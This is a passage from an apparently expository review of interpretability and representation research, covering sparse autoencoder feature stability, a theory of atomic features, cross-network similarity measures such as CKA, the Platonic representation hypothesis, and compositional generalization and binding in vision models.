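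Lim and colleagues looked for a way to predict a feature's stability from a single run. They measured *crowding*, a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, and found that crowded features tended to be more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, the more crowded feature was the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for the more frequently active feature.

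Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation, so crowded features probably didn't pass the test just by matching some other direction nearby. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every run represents with many features. This seems to count against the idea that closely packed features are the easiest to divide arbitrarily, although a feature can have ten close neighbours without lying in a low-dimensional region. All these runs used the same order of training data, which probably made their features easier to match.

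### A theory of atomic features

In October 2026 a theory appeared that would explain both the stable core and the variation around it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a postulate. Every representation is exactly a sum

h(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

over M fixed directions, with no negative strengths and at most K strengths above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed γ > 0, every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries satisfies ‖Σᵢ vᵢaᵢ‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. Two different sets of strengths then never produce the same representation. The triangle meets this condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2, because its three directions add up to zero.

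In their first theorem, Peng and colleagues prove that these features are essentially the only economical description of the representations. They assume that every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under this assumption, no other dictionary that meets the condition on directions can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer than K active features per input. A dictionary of the same size that uses at most K must contain the same features, possibly in a different order, and a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K features on some inputs. They therefore call the features *atomic*.

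The assumption about strengths excludes some familiar cases. The colour-and-shape code describes the sixteen images using a dictionary of eight features, with two active per image. The pair code describes the same images with only one active feature each. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because "red" always has strength 1 in those images. If redness and roundness varied independently, a single "red circle" direction could not reproduce a strongly red but barely round shape. The theorem therefore suits graded properties, such as how positive a review is, better than all-or-nothing ones, such as whether a noun is plural.

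Real dictionaries are smaller than the unknown M and copy activations only roughly. The *recovery principle* covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A well-trained dictionary with m features and the right sparsity recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller remainder, so it keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones. Some condition on the data is unavoidable here, since no method could separate two atoms that always occur together.

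Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary should return in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- A sufficiently large dictionary should contain both the broad and the narrow features of a hierarchy.

They tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. By comparison, at most 15% of principal components matched. These are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and they depend heavily on the data.

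These figures support the theory's qualitative prediction more than its quantitative bound. If the i-th most common atom occurs in proportion to 1/i², the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to √m, where m is the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 4,096, that is 64 times an unknown constant, while the experiment found nearly 3,000. In simulations, Peng and colleagues also recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, and they consider a stronger theorem an open problem.

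In the results for hierarchies, a broad feature can lose cases to narrower ones as the dictionary grows and then regain them, contrary to the common belief that larger dictionaries only split concepts more finely. In a dictionary of 512 features, the feature for texts beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". At 2,048 features, the figure fell to 24% because separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over. At 131,072, it was back to 95%, and the dictionary also had features for the longer beginnings.

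Peng and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries learn "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. If a dictionary has room for only one feature about pets, the best choice is a general pet feature. If it has room for two, the best choices are pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, so no single feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can hold "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. But when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest, the dip for "a" disappeared. Limiting the number of active features too strictly may therefore cause more splitting than having too few features in the dictionary.

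Chanin and colleagues were more pessimistic and doubted that changing size or sparsity would cure absorption. Part of the disagreement comes from an assumption about strengths. Let a parent feature such as "starts with S" have strength p and direction a, and let a child such as "short" have strength c and direction b. Then

p a + c b = (p − c) a + c (a + b)

If parent and child always have equal strength, as in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, p − c is zero and the parent feature can stay inactive without making the reconstruction worse. Peng and colleagues assume that the child is sometimes stronger, in which case p − c would have to be negative, which an autoencoder cannot produce. Experiments are needed to show which assumption fits language models better. The two groups also studied different kinds of model, and results from embedding models may not carry over to the hidden layers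 of a model that writes text.

### Flat circles

Concepts with several dimensions challenge the theory. If the months lie on a flat circle, four directions spaced 90 degrees apart can reproduce every month with at most two active at a time. Rotating all four directions by the same angle works equally well, so two autoencoders may well learn different sets. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that such concepts make some dependence on the random seed inevitable.

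The postulate excludes this case. If K is at least 2, any three atoms must be independent, so a plane can contain at most two. Sums of two directions with positive strengths cannot trace a full circle. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms that don't all lie in one plane can produce circles if their strengths rise and fall together in the right way.

For example, suppose four perpendicular atoms peak in January, April, July and October, and each one's strength is the cosine of its angular distance from the month, or zero if that cosine is negative. Every month then uses at most two atoms. The months form an exact circle in the two dimensions along which they vary most, which account for 82% of the variation. The full loop is not flat, however, because it bends where one pair of atoms gives way to the next, and these bends reveal which four directions are the atoms.

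A circle that was flat in every dimension would refute the theory, but a picture of a circle does not, because such pictures usually show only the two largest dimensions. Peng and colleagues showed that their account is possible by finding small sets of features that reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours in their embedding models. The unstable features in GPT-2 suggest that at least some regions behave more like the flat circle, with many equally good sets of directions.

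### Features in untrained networks

An autoencoder can produce features that seem to make sense even when the model has learned nothing, so a list of such features isn't enough to show that it has found a model's concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as those for trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the models' activations about as accurately.

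A random network still gives different words different activations, just as the random image networks in Hermann and Lampinen's study still carried information about colour. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe, but it reflects the text and hardly anything that training added.

Repeatability is a better test than readability. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though many descriptions still scored highly. The evidence that features recur across runs, sizes and data sets therefore supports the atomic theory more than the readable examples do. Principal components are a useful baseline for the overlap between data sets because they show that similar texts alone do not make every method agree. Repeating the comparison with an untrained embedding model would show how much of the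 overlap comes from training.

### Why match rates are hard to compare

The published rates run from about 2% to over 90%, though ranking them may be misleading. The highest comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026). To sort the steps in a reasoning model's reasoning, they trained an autoencoder with only fifteen features on the model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Across five seeds, 93% of the features matched.

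| Study | Model | Features | What changed | What counts as a match | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | Seed | One-to-one partner | 93% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Seed | Any similar direction, averaged over 95 runs | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | 4,096 | Dictionary size | One-to-one partner in all five larger sizes | About 70% |
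| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | Seed | Any similar direction in both other runs | 64% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Seed | Same partner for reading and writing directions | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 50 million tokens instead of 500 million | Same partner for reading and writing directions | 29% |

All six use a cosine threshold of 0.7 but differ in most other ways. The definition alone can change the percentage. The 75% for GPT-2 falls to 52% if a feature has to reappear in nearly every run. The 29% for Gemma-2-2B rises to 83% if the reading and writing directions only have to yield the same partner, however dissimilar it is.

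That looser figure is somewhat suspect. In one weakly similar pair from another Gemma-2-2B dictionary, one feature responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting, yet both were number 2,782 in their dictionaries. The matching numbers would be very unlikely if the two runs had started from different random weights, so some of the agreement may come from a shared starting point.

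Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries grow, which is one reason why a dictionary of fifteen features has a much higher match rate than one of 131,072. A feature is also more likely to find a match when the other dictionary is larger, and in Peng and colleagues' comparison, the largest dictionary had 32 features for every one in the smaller dictionary. Match rates also count every feature equally, although the features that have no match tend to be rare and have little effect on the model.

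Comparisons that change only one setting, such as Lim and colleagues' change from 64 to 256 active features, are more informative. The most pessimistic and most optimistic results are also compatible. The roughly 2,900 features that persist from a dictionary of 4,096 would make up only about 2% of a dictionary of 131,072, so two dictionaries of the larger size could share all of those features and still disagree about most of the rest.

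## Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Researchers can measure the angle between directions from two autoencoders fitted to the same language model, because the directions lie in the same space. No such angle exists between directions in two separately trained models, because the models have different units, and often different numbers of them. Philosophers were already arguing about this problem in the early 1990s.

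Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's space of activations, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness only makes sense within a single space. Two people have the same space only if its dimensions stand for the same properties, and deciding whether they do is the old problem of deciding whether two people mean the same thing. If they are right, networks with different units can't share a concept, or at least nobody could find out that they did.

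### Colours in different networks

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts, but argued that these relations can be compared without matching the two networks' dimensions. Their method shows the same items to both networks, measures the distance between each pair of items inside each network, and correlates the two lists of distances, so the networks can have different numbers of units. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a representation doesn't change its distances, and scaling all the distances equally doesn't change the correlation.

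They tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample had measurements of its light at several wavelengths. Three input codes represented these measurements as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity over several units, and a fourth gave only the sample's number in the list. The different codes stood in for the different sense organs of different species. They trained five networks, each with three hidden units, on each code.

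Networks with the same code but different starting weights agreed closely, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different measurement codes were above 0.8, and those with the list-number networks were somewhat lower. But two of the measurement codes already arranged the samples almost identically, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The list numbers also contained much of the answer, because the list was in colour order.

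A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Networks with 3 to 10 that were trained on the measurements had an average correlation of 0.93 with networks of other sizes trained the same way, but only 0.23 with the input, so they had not simply copied the input's arrangement. The correlation between networks trained on measurements and networks trained on list numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Their longer article of 2000 compared the rank order of the distances instead and again found similar arrangements in networks with three or more hidden units.

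### What survives of the objection

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that this solves a different problem. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while the dimensions of a space of meanings are properties, and similar brain states need not have similar meanings. They imagine someone whose concept of a rock depends only on hardness, colour and weight. A second person agrees on all three but also has a dimension for being animate, and thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The two concepts match on every dimension the people share, yet they hardly seem the same.

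They also doubt that similarity can replace sameness. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Similar things are alike in some respects but may still differ in the one that matters.

The experiments refute the claim that networks with different units cannot be compared, but they leave open what the shared arrangement means. The experimenters already knew which point in each network came from which colour sample, and they could not have worked this out from the distances alone. For example, rotating the circle of months by 30 degrees moves every month into its neighbour's place without changing any distance. Something outside the space, such as the inputs that produce each point, has to determine which point is January. Churchland came to accept that causes of this kind play a role. Fodor and Lepore answer that if causes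 can fix the meaning of the dimensions, they might fix the meaning of every concept directly, and a concept's position in the space would then add nothing to its meaning.

Their other surviving point is that the effect of a pattern of activity depends on what else the neurons connect to. A pattern that makes an animal flee may have no such effect when the same neurons form part of a larger brain. A concept, as defined here, has to play a part in later computation, and a list of distances cannot show that it does.

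### Kernel alignment

Neuroscientists use a method much like Laakso and Cottrell's under the name *representational similarity analysis*. Machine learning researchers often prefer *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares dot products instead of distances. For each network, they subtract the average representation from every item's representation and then compute the dot product of every pair of items. This gives two tables, K and L, with one row and one column per item. The score is

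CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

which is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers.

Suppose one network sorts things by colour, using a single unit that gives 1 for a cherry, 1 for a fire engine and −2 for a blueberry. Another sorts them by kind, using a unit that gives 1 for the cherry, −2 for the fire engine and 1 for the blueberry. Each unit's values already average 0 across the three objects.

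| Pair of items | Colour network | Kind network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry, cherry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire engine, fire engine | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Blueberry, blueberry | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cherry, fire engine | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Cherry, blueberry | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Fire engine, blueberry | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Each pair of different items occurs twice in the full tables, so the products add up to 9. The squares add up to 36 for each network, so the score is 9/36 = 0.25. A third network with a separate unit for each item scores 0.71 with both of the others, although it groups nothing by colour or by kind. A network can therefore score fairly high without having any of the other network's categories.

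CKA can also miss a concept that accounts for little of the variation in a network's activations. Suppose one network's activations vary three times as strongly with an object's size as with its colour, and another network represents size in the same way but ignores colour. Their CKA score is 0.99, yet a linear probe could read colour perfectly from the first network and not at all from the second. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues suggest that comparisons of primate vision with deep networks may have given contradictory results because researchers mistakenly drew conclusions about mechanisms from similarity scores.

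A similarity measure can also understate how much two networks have in common. Two networks can make identical predictions even though their representations differ by an invertible matrix, as in the earlier example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". CKA ignores rotations but not all invertible linear changes, and it gives the two sets of token vectors in that example a score of only 0.80. Measures based on *canonical correlations* ignore all such changes. But if there are more dimensions than items, a linear map can usually turn any representation into any other, so these measures give high scores even to unrelated representations.

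### Neighbours, stitching and single features

A *mutual nearest-neighbour* score is less strict. For each item, it finds the k closest items in each network and computes the share that the two lists have in common, then averages that share over all items. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, unrelated networks score about 1%. The score ignores how far away the neighbours are, so two networks can get a perfect score even if every distance differs between them.

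All these methods compare activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) contrasts them with functional measures, which compare outputs. Stitching combines the two approaches. Researchers cut two trained networks in the middle and train a small layer, usually linear, to connect the first half of one to the second half of the other. If the combined network performs well, the second half can use what the first half represents.

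This tests use more directly than a table of similarities does, but the connecting layer can supply structure that the first network lacks. With the sixteen coloured shapes, a linear stitch can turn the pair code into the colour-and-shape code by adding up the four red units, the four circle units and so on. The combined network then works perfectly, even though the pair code has no component for red. Fitting the stitch on some of the coloured shapes and testing it on the others would expose the difference between the two codes.

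To identify individual concepts that two networks share, which none of these scores does, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and pair each feature with the feature in the other network whose activity correlates with it most. This works for language models of different sizes because the features don't have to lie in a common space. Two representations can have the same overall geometry even when their individual features don't match. A rotated copy of the colour-and-shape code, for example, has a CKA score of exactly 1 with the original, but its units don't match the original's.

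When a sparse autoencoder feature from one language model has no match in another, it is hard to tell why. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model learn many different features, so a low match rate between models may be due more to the autoencoders than to the models. A fair comparison needs the match rate within each model as a baseline. Peng and colleagues liken the features that recur to a *Swadesh list*, a linguists' list of concepts such as "five", "river" and "red" that have words in practically every human language. Their evidence comes from dictionaries for one embedding model at a time, so it doesn't show that different models share such a list.

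### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern question back to work on "convergent learning" by Li and colleagues in 2015. It summarizes later research as showing that separately trained networks can have similar representations, but that how similar they are varies greatly with the training conditions and the similarity measure.

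In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They gave three reasons. Fewer representations work for a network that has to solve more tasks, a larger network is more likely to reach one of them, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

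The main evidence came from captioned images. An image network represents the pictures, a language model represents the captions, and a score measures how similarly the two group the items. Better language models matched image networks more closely.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of this trend comes from the way researchers measured it. Large networks have more units. For two unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ independent dimensions of variance 1, the squared covariances in a sample of n items are expected to add up to

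d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

instead of 0. For random vectors with d dimensions each, this makes CKA come out at about d/(n + d), so two unrelated networks with 4,096 units would score 0.8 on 1,024 items. With so many dimensions, every item is nearly at right angles to every other, and both tables consist mostly of the items' products with themselves. Real activations vary in fewer directions, which lowers the figure. A corrected version of CKA leaves these products out. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, used it to show that 23 language models share some of their responses to context.

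Large networks also have more layers, and so more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers usually report the best score over all pairs, which tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds that reporting only the maximum hides the layers in which the agreement arises.

### After recalibration

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, recomputed the best score over all layers, and repeated this many times. The threshold τ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed. The calibrated score is

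max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a score of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.26, so calibration can reverse the order of two comparisons.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. After calibration, the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on distances after the best rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but have little in common in their overall geometry or even in the distances between neighbours. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis.

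You et al. object that this comparison changes two things at once, since CKA is both global and sensitive to exact sizes. So they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they joined all 1,024 items using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap remained after calibration and generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did.

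They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. Under a moderate version, where a 10% difference cuts a link's weight to 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. Stricter rules always lower a score, but these also flattened its rise with model size. They consider the important distinction to be between relations and distances, at both local and global scales.

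The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it seems. The shortest network of links includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join an item to its nearest neighbour. This overlap between the measures may be one reason their scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

### More images and more captions

The agreement about neighbours also depends on how many items researchers compare. The ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier might be almost any pictures of dogs in a collection of a thousand pictures, but they have to be very similar terriers in a collection of a million. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement between image and language models drops as the collection grows. Their agreement on broad classes is close to that between two models of the same type, but their agreement on the order of items within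 a class is lower. Longer captions increase the agreement, but only up to a point.

The same study found that, among recent language models, better results on reasoning tests no longer come with better agreement with image networks. This is the most direct evidence against the prediction that representations will keep converging as models improve.

Captions are a further source of error, because people can describe the same scene differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) uses several captions per image to separate a language model's representation of the scene from its representation of the wording. Models differ in how consistently they represent captions of the same scene, and this consistency changes with size within a family. Correcting for it changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with size. A larger model may therefore appear closer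 to an image network partly because wording affects it less.

### World, data or design

Different networks might learn the same concepts because the world has a structure that any good learner will find, because they were trained on similar data, or because they have similar designs and training goals. Comparing networks that differ in some of these respects but not others helps to separate these explanations.

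| Comparison | Shared | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laakso and Cottrell, size experiment | Colour samples, input code, labels | Number of hidden units, starting weights | Average correlation of 0.93 |
| Karkada and colleagues, months | Patterns of co-occurrence in English | Word embeddings or large language models | A circle in both |
| Shai and colleagues, five processes | Artificial data, next-token prediction | Transformers or recurrent networks | Separate factors, less consistently in recurrent networks |
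| Kumar and colleagues, skulls | Final picture, layers | Open-ended breeding or gradient descent | Very different internal structure |
| Gröger and colleagues, images and text | Scenes that people photograph and describe | Type of input, training goal | Shared neighbours, little shared geometry |

Networks can agree without sharing a design. Word embeddings are far simpler than transformers, yet both arrange the months in a circle. The weaker result for recurrent networks suggests that design still matters. The skull networks show that networks with the same target and layers can still disagree.

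Networks can agree just because they share a training goal. Laakso and Cottrell's networks had to give each of five colours its own output unit, and these outputs are equally far apart. Training therefore pushed every network to form five well-separated groups, whatever the relations among the colours. Some of the image networks in the later comparisons also learned from human categories or captions, which links them indirectly to language. But that link can't fully explain the agreement, because Gröger and colleagues found a similar trend with video networks that had not been fine-tuned on human labels.

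The rise in agreement with capability is harder to interpret because better language models usually have more units and more and better training data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate capability from data quality in their comparison. Separating these causes would require training models of the same size on different data, and models of different sizes on the same data, until they performed equally well.

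Agreement between image and text networks is the best evidence that their shared concepts reflect structure in the world, since pixels and words have almost nothing in common on the surface. However, people use the same categories when they choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both networks may learn to group dogs together because people do. A stronger test would use image networks trained on footage from cameras that nobody had aimed.

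## Reusing concepts in new combinations, languages and tasks

Two networks can share a concept and both fail to apply it outside the situations in which they learned it. In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this possibility into a general objection to neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds thoughts from parts by rules has both abilities or neither, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule, but a network could have one ability without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might happen to be systematic, but argued that nothing about networks in general explains why minds always are.

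Their example requires the network both to recognise familiar parts in a new combination and to track which part plays which role.

### What new combinations require

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, took the first ability and worked backwards from success. They consider an encoder that turns each image into a vector, and a linear readout for each concept. The encoder stays fixed while gradient descent trains the readouts on some of the possible combinations. They set three conditions:

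- *Divisibility:* for every combination of concept values, there is some point in the space to which the readouts assign exactly that combination.
- *Transferability:* readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all combinations.
- *Stability:* readouts trained on any two permitted sets give every input the same probabilities.

Transferability implies divisibility. Stability has a narrow meaning here, since only the readouts' training data change.

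The theorem covers k two-valued concepts. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets that consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three conditions hold, the representation of every image is a sum

z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

where cᵢ is the value of concept i and the vector uᵢ(cᵢ) depends on nothing else. The difference between a concept's two vectors is also perpendicular to the corresponding difference for every other concept. Uselis and colleagues therefore present the linear representation hypothesis as a consequence of generalising to new combinations, where others had treated it as an observation.

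### Two colours and two shapes

With two concepts, both rules allow the same training sets, which are any three of the four images. In one example, the red circle is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (4, 0), the red square at (0, 2) and the blue square at (4, 2). Gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which cuts the shortest line between the two classes in half. The boundary between red and blue is therefore x = 2, whichever image is left out of training.

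If we shift both squares to the right, each representation is still the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, but the colour and shape differences are no longer perpendicular.

| Shift of the squares | Colour boundary without the blue square | Colour boundary without the blue circle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 2 | x = 2 | All images correct, same boundary |
| 0.5 | 4x − y = 8 | x = 2.5 | All images correct, different boundaries |
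| 6 | x − 3y = 2 | x = 8 | The second readout calls the blue circle red |

With a shift of 0.5, transfer succeeds but stability fails. For example, the first readout classifies the point (2.25, 0) as blue and the second classifies it as red. Larger shifts also break transfer, first for shape and then, for shifts beyond 2, for colour.

The proof uses the same geometry. When only one training image is blue, that image must lie at the edge of the margin. Every image is the only one of its colour in some training set, and stability means the boundary is the same for all these sets. So all red images have a colour score of 1 and all blue images have a score of −1, and changing the shape does not change the colour score. Likewise, circles have a shape score of 1 and squares have a score of −1.

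The last step is to show that the shortest line from the blue circle to the red class ends at the red circle. Suppose it ends a fraction t of the way from the red circle to the red square, and the shortest line from the blue class to the red circle starts a fraction s of the way from the blue circle to the blue square. Stability makes the two lines parallel and equally long, so they change the shape score by the same amount. The first changes it by −2t and the second by 2s, so −2t = 2s. Neither fraction can be negative, so both are 0. The step from blue to red is then the same for circles and squares and perpendicular to the step between shapes, so the four images form a rectangle.

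The proof assumes a fixed scale for the readout's weights, although on data like these the weights keep growing during training and only their direction settles. The right angles are compatible with the earlier finding that a model's predictions don't determine angles, because the widest margin depends on Euclidean distance.

### Learning from a few examples

Conversely, if the images form such a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, the closest red and blue images differ only in colour. Training on one such pair is enough to put the colour boundary in the right place. With twenty concepts, 21 well-chosen examples can train readouts that work for all 1,048,576 combinations.

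This is an ideal case of transfer learning, but the choice of examples matters. The combinations form 524,288 pairs that differ only in colour, so an arbitrary sample must contain at least 524,289 combinations to be certain of including both members of a pair. A random sample of 1,000 probably contains no pair that differs only in a given concept. Readouts trained on it may still work on most new combinations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

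### Tests on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues checked how closely existing image models fit this description. CLIP learned to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so the vector for the text "a photo of a cat" can serve as a linear readout for cats. SigLIP is a later model of the same type, and DINO learned from images alone.

The main tests used three collections of images with known factors. In one, dSprites, six factors such as shape, size and position combine to give 180,000 images. If each image's representation were exactly the sum of vectors for its factor values, 49 vectors would be enough to reproduce all 180,000 representations. Uselis and colleagues estimated the vector for a value such as "square" by averaging the representations of all images with that value. They measured how much of the variation the sums reproduced, counting only the directions that the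 readouts use and rescaling those directions so that a few large ones could not dominate. In one artificial example, vectors that carried no information about the second of two concepts scored 0.99 without the rescaling and 0.56 with it.

The trained models scored about 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect sum. A CLIP network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the images. Directions for different concepts had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models, compared with 0.32 in the random network. The trained models' concept directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, though less so than random directions in 768 dimensions, which would average about 0.03.

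Uselis and colleagues trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. In all three collections, accuracy on the new combinations was higher for models whose representations were better described as sums. The trend held for other training fractions until accuracy approached its maximum.

This is a correlation across models, and a generally better model could score higher on both measures. Nobody tested whether making an encoder's representation more additive improves its readouts. The combinations were new to the readouts, but the encoders' training data may have included similar ones. The theorem doesn't cover how an encoder learns.

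Stability is the most demanding assumption because it requires each input to get the same probabilities whichever permitted set is used for training. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and show that without it, readouts can classify every combination perfectly even though the representations are not sums. They leave extending the theorem to approximate stability for future work. Current models handle many new combinations with scores near 0.5, so reuse can evidently be useful without meeting the theorem's ideal. The theorem is only a partial answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn because it describes what a systematic encoder would look like but does not establish why training must produce one.

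### More concepts than dimensions

A space cannot have more perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a representation that meets all three conditions needs at least one dimension per concept. Divisibility alone requires this. For example, three yes-or-no readouts on a plane correspond to three lines, which divide it into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three concepts.

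The minimum is one dimension per concept, however many values each concept has. For example, four colours can sit at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a single axis. If colour j has the readout 2jx − j², the correct colour's readout is the largest at each of these positions. At x = 3, the four readouts are 5, 8, 9 and 8. In experiments with artificial data, networks trained with the standard loss came close to this minimum, while those trained with a loss that scores each value separately needed about twice as many dimensions.

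The minimum does not rule out superposition, because it applies only if every combination of concepts can occur, including all of them at once. If at most three of 1,000 features can be active at once, the same counting argument gives a minimum of only three dimensions, although Garg and colleagues showed that reading the features reliably takes many more. A model with linear readouts and more concepts than dimensions must therefore get some combinations wrong, presumably mostly combinations of many concepts that rarely occur in its data.

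### The binding problem

Even a representation that exactly equals the sum of its concept vectors cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", because both sums have the same three terms. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover how attributes are bound to objects.

Hinton and colleagues described the *binding problem* in 1986 using dots on a square. One group of units encodes horizontal position and another encodes vertical position, so a single dot activates one unit in each group. Two dots activate two units in each group, but the activity doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical position. Dots at (1, 1) and (2, 2) therefore produce the same activity as dots at (1, 2) and (2, 1).

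Using a unit for each pair of coordinates would remove the ambiguity, but 100 such units can distinguish only 10 positions along each axis, while the same number split equally into a separate group for each axis can distinguish 50. The pair code for coloured shapes can likewise represent a red circle and a blue square together without confusion, but its unit for a red circle can't be reused to represent red or circles in other combinations.

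For facts such as "chimpanzees like onions", Hinton and colleagues suggested using a separate group of units for each role. The pattern for chimpanzees is active in the "agent" group, the pattern for onions in the "patient" group, and a third group represents liking. The roles are local, but each item is still a pattern over many units. The drawback is that chimpanzees need one pattern as agents and another as patients, each with its own weights.

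*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much binding a representation contains. Suppose a scene is equally likely to show either a red circle and a blue square, or a red square and a blue circle. Both scenes contain red, blue, a circle and a square, so a complete list of features leaves one bit of uncertainty about which objects are there. Binding information is how much of this remaining uncertainty the representation removes. A sum of colour and shape vectors removes none of it, because the sum is the same for both scenes.

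Researchers trained probes to estimate how much binding information, or information about which features belong together, vision transformers hold. These models divide an image into patches and keep one vector for each patch and another that summarises the whole image. The summary vector held less than half of the binding information, and most of what it held could be read only by multiplying pairs of activations. The patch vectors together held almost all of it, so the models lose much of it when they compress the scene into a single vector. *Object-centric* networks try to avoid this by learning a separate representation for each object. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, noted that researchers still knew little about how useful these representations were for later tasks.

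### How current models bind features

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still make binding errors. Huang and colleagues describe tests in which a model's descriptions became less accurate as more objects in the scene shared features. In another test, a model asked to describe one cell of a grid puzzle reported "a triangle with an X inside", combining shapes from two neighbouring cells. Cutting the grid into separate images greatly reduced such mistakes.

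*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces errors in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to the same overlap between representations that makes features reusable. The model had to find a target, such as a green T, among other coloured shapes. Objects that shared a colour or shape had similar representations, and the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

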